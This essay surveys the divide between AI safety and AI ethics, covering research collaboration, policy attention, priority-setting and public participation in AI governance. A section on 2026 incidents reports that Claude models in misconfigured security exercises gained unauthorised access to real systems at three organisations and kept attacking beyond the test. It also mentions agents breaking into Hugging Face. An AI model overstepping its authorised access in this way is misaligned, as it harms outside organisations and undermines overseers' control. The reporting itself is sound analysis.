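Competition for talent is even harder to observe. The closest large study is by Roytburg and Miller, who measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety), based on the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, and scored authors the same way across all their papers.

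About 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, well above the roughly 50% expected if authors in two camps of similar size chose partners at random.

The 83% figure probably overstates the divide, though. Of the network's 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller's percentages are consistent only if everyone counted belongs to one of two camps, so the calculation must have left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side.

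Roytburg and Miller also say in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide, since almost any network of co-authors depends on a few prolific people to connect it.

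The distances between researchers show a similar pattern. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are about as far from each other as from safety researchers.

Even if the two groups of researchers never wrote papers together, that wouldn't prove they were rivals. Heart surgeons and cancer specialists rarely write papers together, but few people would conclude that they compete for patients. Researchers may stay apart because they use different methods, have never met or dislike each other, and a map of co-authors looks the same in each case. To find competition for talent, somebody would have to follow individual careers and see whether people who might have studied discrimination moved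 to research on catastrophic risks when jobs there became easier to get.

How researchers write about each other's field is more informative. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify 3,536 AI safety and AI ethics papers by how they treat the other field. About 95% ignored it or engaged with it very little. Another 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 tried to connect them, and only 32 attacked the other field's framing. Of those, 26 were ethics papers, including work that makes the distraction argument.

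These counts are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labels agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their labels. But even if the model missed half of the papers that engage with the other field, about nine in ten would still not engage with that field. Indifference is much more common than conflict in published research, though arguments on social media and forums may well be angrier.

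### Lawmakers' time

Swoboda and colleagues argue that politicians have kept working on present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms.

The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park fits the distraction argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit, which nobody expects to spend much time on local air pollution. The comparison is a reasonable defence of one summit, as long as the other bodies deal with those harms.

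Loi and colleagues are more worried about access. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues call this a direct channel of influence. The placement shows that the movement had somebody close to an important lawmaker, but it doesn't show what Heinrich would have done otherwise, or that Katz neglected present harms.

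New York's RAISE Act may be better evidence for the critics, because it doesn't cover discrimination by hiring tools. But the legislature might not have passed a law on hiring tools even if it had never considered catastrophe. Critics would need to find a bill on present harms that stalled because legislators were spending their time on extinction risk.

Talk of extinction could also hurt both causes. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, warns that it can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can put off practical lawmakers who think it sounds like science fiction. The distraction argument is most plausible for lawmakers, because their time is harder to expand than public concern or charitable budgets, but there is little evidence for or against it.

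### The case for putting catastrophe first

Anyone dividing a single budget between catastrophic and present harms has to rank them, even if the two rarely compete elsewhere. People who put catastrophe first usually cite its scale, its irreversibility and how few people work on preventing it.

Suppose a donor has $10 million and two proposals. One would correct a biased health algorithm and save 200 lives. The other would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, its expected benefit is

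8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800 lives.

Given these numbers, the donor should choose the work on extinction even without counting future generations. The title *Big bang, low bar* means that a big enough disaster deserves attention even when it is improbable.

Extinction is irreversible, which strengthens the case for working on catastrophic risks. A hospital that finds a biased algorithm can't bring back the patients it failed, but it can protect future ones. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Neglect is a weaker reason to prioritise these risks than it was, because funding for AI safety is growing quickly.

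### Uncertain numbers and existing duties

The donor's choice depends on how much the project would lower the chance of extinction, which nobody can measure. If it lowered the chance by one in 100 million, it would save 80 expected lives, and the donor should fix the health algorithm instead. No experiment could tell the two probabilities apart.

Loi and colleagues call this false precision. Repeated tosses show how likely a coin is to land heads, but estimates of when advanced AI will arrive come from expert opinions about something that has never happened. A defender could answer that people often have to act on such judgements. Engineers decide how high to build a sea wall without having seen the worst possible storm. The true risk could also be higher than the estimate. Even so, a ranking that changes with a guess shouldn't decide a whole field's priorities.

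Loi and colleagues also suspect that calculations favour dangers with short, simple causes. They describe a longer route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't respond to an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but accept that the suspected bias needs more research.

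Their deeper objection is that rights can't be traded off like quantities. On this view, a company whose hiring tool wrongly rejected a job applicant still owes her a remedy, even if it could prevent more harm by spending the money on pandemic research. This seems right about the company, but it is less convincing as a guide for researchers who had nothing to do with the tool. They didn't wrong the applicant, so they are freer to choose another problem. Duties to people already harmed therefore give companies a strong reason to repair the damage they cause, but give everyone in AI safety a weaker reason to change subject.

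Loi and colleagues go too far when they say that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist calculations dominate, because many people who fear AI are worried about those alive today. *Views on AI aren't binary* suggests that the disagreement stems partly from how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Values differ too. Safety researchers tend to want to protect as many people as possible, while ethics researchers tend to put those who already bear the heaviest burdens first. New evidence about how AI systems behave could reduce the disagreement about likelihood, but it wouldn't settle how to weigh a large group against a badly treated one.

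### Shared causes and remedies

Catastrophic and present harms can have the same causes. *Views on AI aren't binary* says that people focused on either kind of harm worry about competitive pressure and a lack of accountability. A company rushing to beat its rivals may skip tests for both racial bias and dangerous abilities.

Some remedies work for both catastrophic and present harms. Kasirzadeh recommends an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, and independent bodies that audit models and repeat developers' tests. The database could hold reports of both a hiring tool that rejected qualified Black applicants and an agent that escaped its test environment.

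Sharing an institution doesn't remove every trade-off. An auditor might compare thousands of CVs to find racial bias, but would need biologists and tight security to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. Time spent on one test can't be spent on the other. But either kind of auditor needs independence, a legal right to inspect models and protection for the staff who talk to it. Campaigners for both causes could win these things together and argue about the tests later.

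Liability, which makes companies pay for the damage they cause, probably does more to prevent discrimination and moderate accidents than to prevent the worst outcomes. It gives a company a reason to prevent any harm that somebody could successfully sue over. But a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

Safeguards can also conflict with each other. For example, some filters mistake African American English for abuse, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a model both private and resistant to attack is harder than achieving either alone. These conflicts are good subjects for joint research, but none of the 59 papers that connect the two fields deals with resistance to attacks. Most joint work is about values and governance rather than engineering.

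### Present harms that build up

Present harms could also cause a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops the idea of accumulative risk, which some labour critics use. On this account, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their labour.

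Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices, governments monitor their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot, and many no longer trust official information enough to cooperate. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

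One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This reply is only partly convincing, because connections also let countries send each other food, engineers and vaccines. Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh treats this unpredictability as a reason to watch for early warning signs and run simulations.

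The scenario also relies heavily on its final shock. An attack that blacked out three continents would be a disaster in any society, so it isn't clear how much the earlier harms add. But a country would probably recover faster if its citizens trusted their government, which is enough to make the idea worth studying.

If the idea is right, part of the distraction argument fails, because work on some present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. A biased hiring tool at a few firms is unlikely to cause a civilisation to collapse, and the applicants it rejects still deserve help. Researchers who cared about present harms only as steps towards collapse would neglect many victims.

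Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. The sector bodies would need staff who understand discrimination, surveillance and employment, so ethics researchers would be obvious hires.

### Models that broke into real companies

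Two events from 2026 are hard to classify as either catastrophic or present harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

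The models were doing exercises that required breaking into a practice system and finding something hidden there. They were told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but an outside testing company had misconfigured it and left them connected. The incidents dated back to April, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, but Anthropic announced them only at the end of July. By September it had documented a fourth incident. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, describes both flawed reasoning by the models and weak safeguards around them.

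Real organisations had intruders in their systems, so this was a present-day harm. A contractor's mistake made it possible, as in many ordinary security failures. But the models also kept attacking systems outside the test, the sort of behaviour that people who fear a loss of control want to understand. Anthropic found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions, so the incidents are weak evidence of scheming and better evidence of recklessness.

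Concern about catastrophe helped to cause this harm, because companies run such tests partly to find out how dangerous their models are. The remedies would appeal to both camps, because supporting them doesn't require an opinion about extinction. Testers should confirm that a test is cut off from the internet before it starts, check the records soon afterwards and quickly tell anyone affected.

### The strike on a school in Minab

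On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site as a target.

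*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to this summary, the officials blamed the strike on outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates these findings, in which AI is one cause among several. Old images could have misled human analysts too. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision.

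The death toll of the school strike in Iran was about three times New York's threshold for a catastrophic risk. No model escaped from its developer or helped a terrorist make a weapon, so the strike doesn't resemble the disasters that most company safety frameworks describe, and it doesn't look much like the harm from a biased hiring tool either. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

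Safety and ethics researchers could both contribute to the study of targeting systems. Safety researchers could test how a system behaves when its information is out of date, and whether officers notice its mistakes when they have little time to check. Ethics researchers could study who is responsible for the deaths when a person approves the system's recommendation.

The distraction argument explains little about Minab. The staff cuts were in the Pentagon's office for protecting civilians, and there is no sign that the money went to research on extinction. Researchers in both fields also lack the same information. The Pentagon delayed its review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late October, the Pentagon still hadn't published the findings of a separate investigation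 that began in March.

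## Who should decide the priorities

Safety and ethics researchers could both study military targeting systems, but someone has to decide whether to fund that work before research on biased hiring tools or biological threats. Governments have more need than private donors and companies to explain who made that choice and why, because they spend public money, while donors and companies spend their own.

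### Why technical research can't set its own priorities

In 2023 Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. In a *Science* article that year, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued that the field couldn't answer critical questions with its technical agenda. They said only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's current and potential dangers.

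One premise of the argument is that safety is partly a judgement about values. An engineer can measure what a filter blocks at each cut-off, but she cannot measure how many harmless posts are worth losing to stop one threat. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) had already argued that every technology is political, and that keeping one safe for everybody it affects requires citizens to keep participating.

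The other premise is that harm depends on incentives and power as well as on the model. Lazar made this point at a Stanford workshop in November 2023, where he said the best hope of setting a goal such as safety was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of how technology interacts with incentives and power (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*).

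This would change what researchers test. To study biological misuse, they might check whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, then watch novices try to follow them and find out whether suppliers would sell the materials. To study a benefits system, they would measure its error rate and check whether caseworkers ever overrule it. Hiring would change too. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) recommends a policy brief that urges governments to recruit people trained in the humanities and social sciences.

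All this improves the research but doesn't settle who should decide the priorities. A panel of sociologists and engineers would still be a panel of experts, and it could set priorities without consulting anyone else.

### Three claims to authority

Suppose a government has £100 million to divide between research on biological misuse of AI and research on discriminatory benefits systems. Such systems already exist. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Experts, elected representatives and the people harmed could each claim the right to divide the money.

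Experts are best placed to estimate what the research would achieve. Suppose they expect the whole budget to prevent 100 deaths on average if it goes to biological misuse, or 20,000 wrongful refusals if it goes to benefits systems. The two are equally valuable if preventing 200 wrongful refusals matters as much as saving one life. An official who thinks preventing 100 refusals matters as much as saving a life should favour benefits systems, while one who thinks it takes 500 should favour biology. A microbiologist has no special knowledge of how many it takes, and may also overrate the importance of microbiology.

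Scientists have had to share such decisions before. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* looks at early nuclear weapons, biotechnology in the 1970s, and polygraphs and other forensic methods. Scientists and engineers did not have sole control over how society assessed and governed any of these technologies. These cases show that sharing control is normal, though not that it always led to better decisions.

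Elected representatives have the best claim to decide how to weigh refused benefit claims against deaths from an engineered pandemic, because taxpayers provide the money and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly. But a majority that never claims benefits may care little about people who do. Foreigners and future generations have no vote, though such a pandemic could kill them too.

People whom a benefits system has wrongly refused know things that its designers may not, such as how long an appeal takes when the rent is due. They also suffer if the research fails. But giving them authority for these reasons strongly favours research on benefits systems, because the victims of those systems are already known, while a future pandemic could harm anybody. If these were the only grounds for setting priorities, there would be little money for preventing disasters that haven't happened yet.

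A theorem from technical safety research gives some support to including the people harmed in setting priorities. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell considered a system that maximises a score covering only some of the things a person cares about. Under mild assumptions, the system eventually makes that person extremely badly off, because it takes resources away from whatever the score omits. Hadfield-Menell told the Stanford workshop that the same mathematics applies when a score omits what some members of a society care about.

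Suppose a benefits office spends 60 hours a week catching fraud and 40 hours rechecking refusals. It then buys software that assigns these hours to maximise the amount of fraud caught. Every hour moved from rechecking to fraud work catches more fraud, so the software assigns no hours to rechecking. Claimants are then worse off than before.

The theorem's result depends on its assumptions, as Valenzuela and Harding note. If wrongful refusals led to lawsuits that kept staff from catching fraud, the software might preserve some rechecks. The theorem also shows that the score must include claimants' interests, but not that claimants must set it. An expert could add wrongful refusals to the score, but one who has never depended on benefits may not think to do so.

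The best arrangement would probably split the decision. Experts would estimate results, elected representatives would choose how to weigh them, and people who had been refused benefits would help define the harm and review the work. Guaranteeing a minimum amount of research on each subject would protect claimants from an indifferent majority and keep pandemic research from being neglected because future pandemics have no victims yet.

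### Public input on chatbots

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, the list of principles that constitutional AI uses to guide how a chatbot behaves. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the organisers considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI, but chose a sample meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't let them include race, according to the research paper of the same name (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024).

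The organisers also screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants had been confused and written off-topic statements. The screening made the answers more useful, but it would have excluded a benefits claimant who had never heard of ChatGPT, however much other software had affected her life.

Participants proposed principles and voted on each other's proposals. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, A and B, and scored each proposal:

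Consensus = share of A who agree × share of B who agree

A proposed principle with 90% support in both groups scored 0.81 and passed the cut-off of about 0.72. One with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scored 0.475 and failed. A large group therefore couldn't outvote a small one, but either could block a principle that mattered greatly to the other. The formula gave no special protection to a racial minority whose members were spread across both groups.

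The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution, and the model trained on the public's showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The differences in bias were small, and the two models were equally good at language and mathematics.

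*Model Card Claude 3* (2024) reports that Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights drawn from the experiment. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but described no public vote.

In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Abiri (2026) criticises the new document for not mentioning the 2023 experiment. Abiri treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which overstates the disagreement, because an idea missing from one list doesn't necessarily conflict with anything on the other. Abiri's main objection, that a company can be open about its rules without being accountable to the people they affect, is more convincing.

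OpenAI began by funding outside experiments, awarding $100,000 in 2023 to each of ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that people's views often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Some teams found that participants they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions because speech-recognition software handled Tagalog and other local languages badly.

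Two years later, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement between the people and the model. But the company had trained that model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec and may have raised the figure.

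OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested and postponed or rejected others. Its staff chose the prompts and reviewed the changes, and didn't check the final proposals with participants. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of feedback. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who advised the 2023 programme, writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the programme never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

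Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, whom AI developers often overlook. The discussions led to rules that differed in important ways from those of developers. Participants said the process made them feel empowered. But the researchers wrote up the rules themselves, and some of the audience at the Stanford workshop doubted that a leading AI developer could give such a process democratic legitimacy.

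A government can consult the public instead. In 2024 Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about fraudulent online adverts made with AI. Tang, the country's first digital minister, says that it then chose 447 people who, as a group, matched the wider population, and that they discussed the question at tables of ten.

Participants in the company experiments had some influence over a chatbot's manners and values, but they couldn't decide two things that matter more to the critics: whether to release a model and how much to spend on research into bias.

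### Governments as deciders

Elected governments have a stronger claim to set public priorities than companies do, but two of them have moved away from the critics' concerns. The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

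If the institute had to divide the £100 million under that remit, biological misuse would presumably get all of it. Another public body could still pay for research on benefits systems, which often use fairly simple software that outsiders can study. But bias in the most advanced models is harder to study without the institute's expertise and access to companies. Before the name change, a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute had already questioned whether investing in technical expertise alone would lead to safety.

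The United States made a similar change. According to Data & Society, a federal advisory committee recommended in 2024 that the US AI Safety Institute treat safety as "an expansive field" that included broader societal concerns. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as risks to cybersecurity and from biological and chemical weapons.

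Voters had elected both governments the year before, but the institutes' remits were hardly an election issue, so the changes are weak evidence of what the public wanted. Governments can also leave much of the decision to companies, which already lobby over binding rules. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, described in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

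Critics may not always want elected officials to prevail over AI companies. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Many opponents of surveillance would have sided with Anthropic, even though only the department answered to an elected president. Abiri argues that legislatures and treaties should settle such questions, so that the answer doesn't depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude.

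In May 2026, California opened an online consultation on AI to all its residents, and their answers were closer to the critics' priorities. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

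People chose whether to take part, so the participants may not represent Californians as a whole. The result still suggests that public control could move priorities towards the critics' concerns, especially corporate power. It is less clear that work on racial harm would benefit as much, since a majority could support accountability in general but give little thought to filters that misclassify African American English.

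### Whether fear of catastrophe belongs to an elite

Polls can partly test the claim that only an elite worries about catastrophe. In a 2025 survey by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Most people therefore don't share the priorities of researchers who put extinction first. But the result counts against the idea that richer or whiter members of the public rank extinction higher, because it came last in their groups too.

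People can rank a danger last and still worry about it. Someone who is terrified of losing her job and fairly frightened of extinction would rank extinction second, and could easily rank it last on a longer list. To test the claim properly, pollsters would have to ask separately how worried people are about each danger, then compare the answers by race and income.

General polls about AI can't settle this. In a 2026 NBC News poll, American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Dislike of AI is not confined to an elite, but people can dislike it because of data centres or job losses without fearing catastrophe.

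People who campaign against extinction are a much narrower group than the public. Transformer describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The crowd's size and makeup are good evidence of who joins the movement, but not of who would want protection from a pandemic.

### A broader movement and the shortage of time

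Transformer argues that the safety movement needs many more people, because its strategy of quietly persuading officials and executives hasn't worked. Politicians respond to voters, and voters are already upset about jobs, surveillance and their children. Safety campaigners could join them, since gradual disempowerment and loss of control are extensions of existing fears about lost jobs and concentrated power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says the people most affected should be at the centre of the movement, because they will fight hardest.

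The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement that campaigns on everything could end up dropping existential risk. He also fears that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, would make poor policy and damage experts' credibility. This is a real danger if legislators have time for only one AI bill. But if existential risk is already the public's lowest priority, campaigning on it alone may not get it into a bill either.

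A broader movement also wouldn't necessarily give its new members any authority. John Sherman, who campaigns against extinction, describes other concerns as "side roads" to his destination. A content moderator in Nairobi might reasonably want the movement to treat better working conditions as a goal in their own right. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, is closer to the critics' position. He says a solution can't benefit him if "brown people don't have a voice" in it.

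The strongest practical objection to public control is that urgent technical work can't wait for people to agree. If a model breaks into a company's servers, engineers have to stop it within hours, and a public meeting could reveal the weakness to other attackers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, accepts this but argues that a citizens' assembly could set limits on emergency action in advance, leave specialists to diagnose and stop the attack, and judge afterwards whether they had acted legitimately.

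Research budgets are less urgent. A government could keep existing projects running, including the biological research in the £100 million example, while a citizens' assembly spent several months discussing benefits systems and other priorities for the following year.

Landemore proposes a faster start for global decisions, in which AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology and produce a draft within months. Online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies would revise the draft if time allowed. She admits that the chatbots could distort the answers, and cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found leading models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of a global survey. The companies would also be running a consultation about their own power, so she wants governments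 and the United Nations to take charge of the later stages.

The speed of AI development could be a public decision. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag and eat well for days, but each is tempted to chase a hare if he doubts that the others will cooperate. Similarly, companies might all prefer a slower, safer race but keep racing at the current pace because they don't trust each other.

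Landemore and Tang think companies need a way to check whether rivals are keeping their promises, and a witness everyone believes. Evaluators hired by the companies and working to the companies' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. It's hard to see why Washington or Beijing would accept the assembly's judgement if they reject each other's. But the proposal answers part of the objection about urgency, because a slower race would give the public more time to decide.
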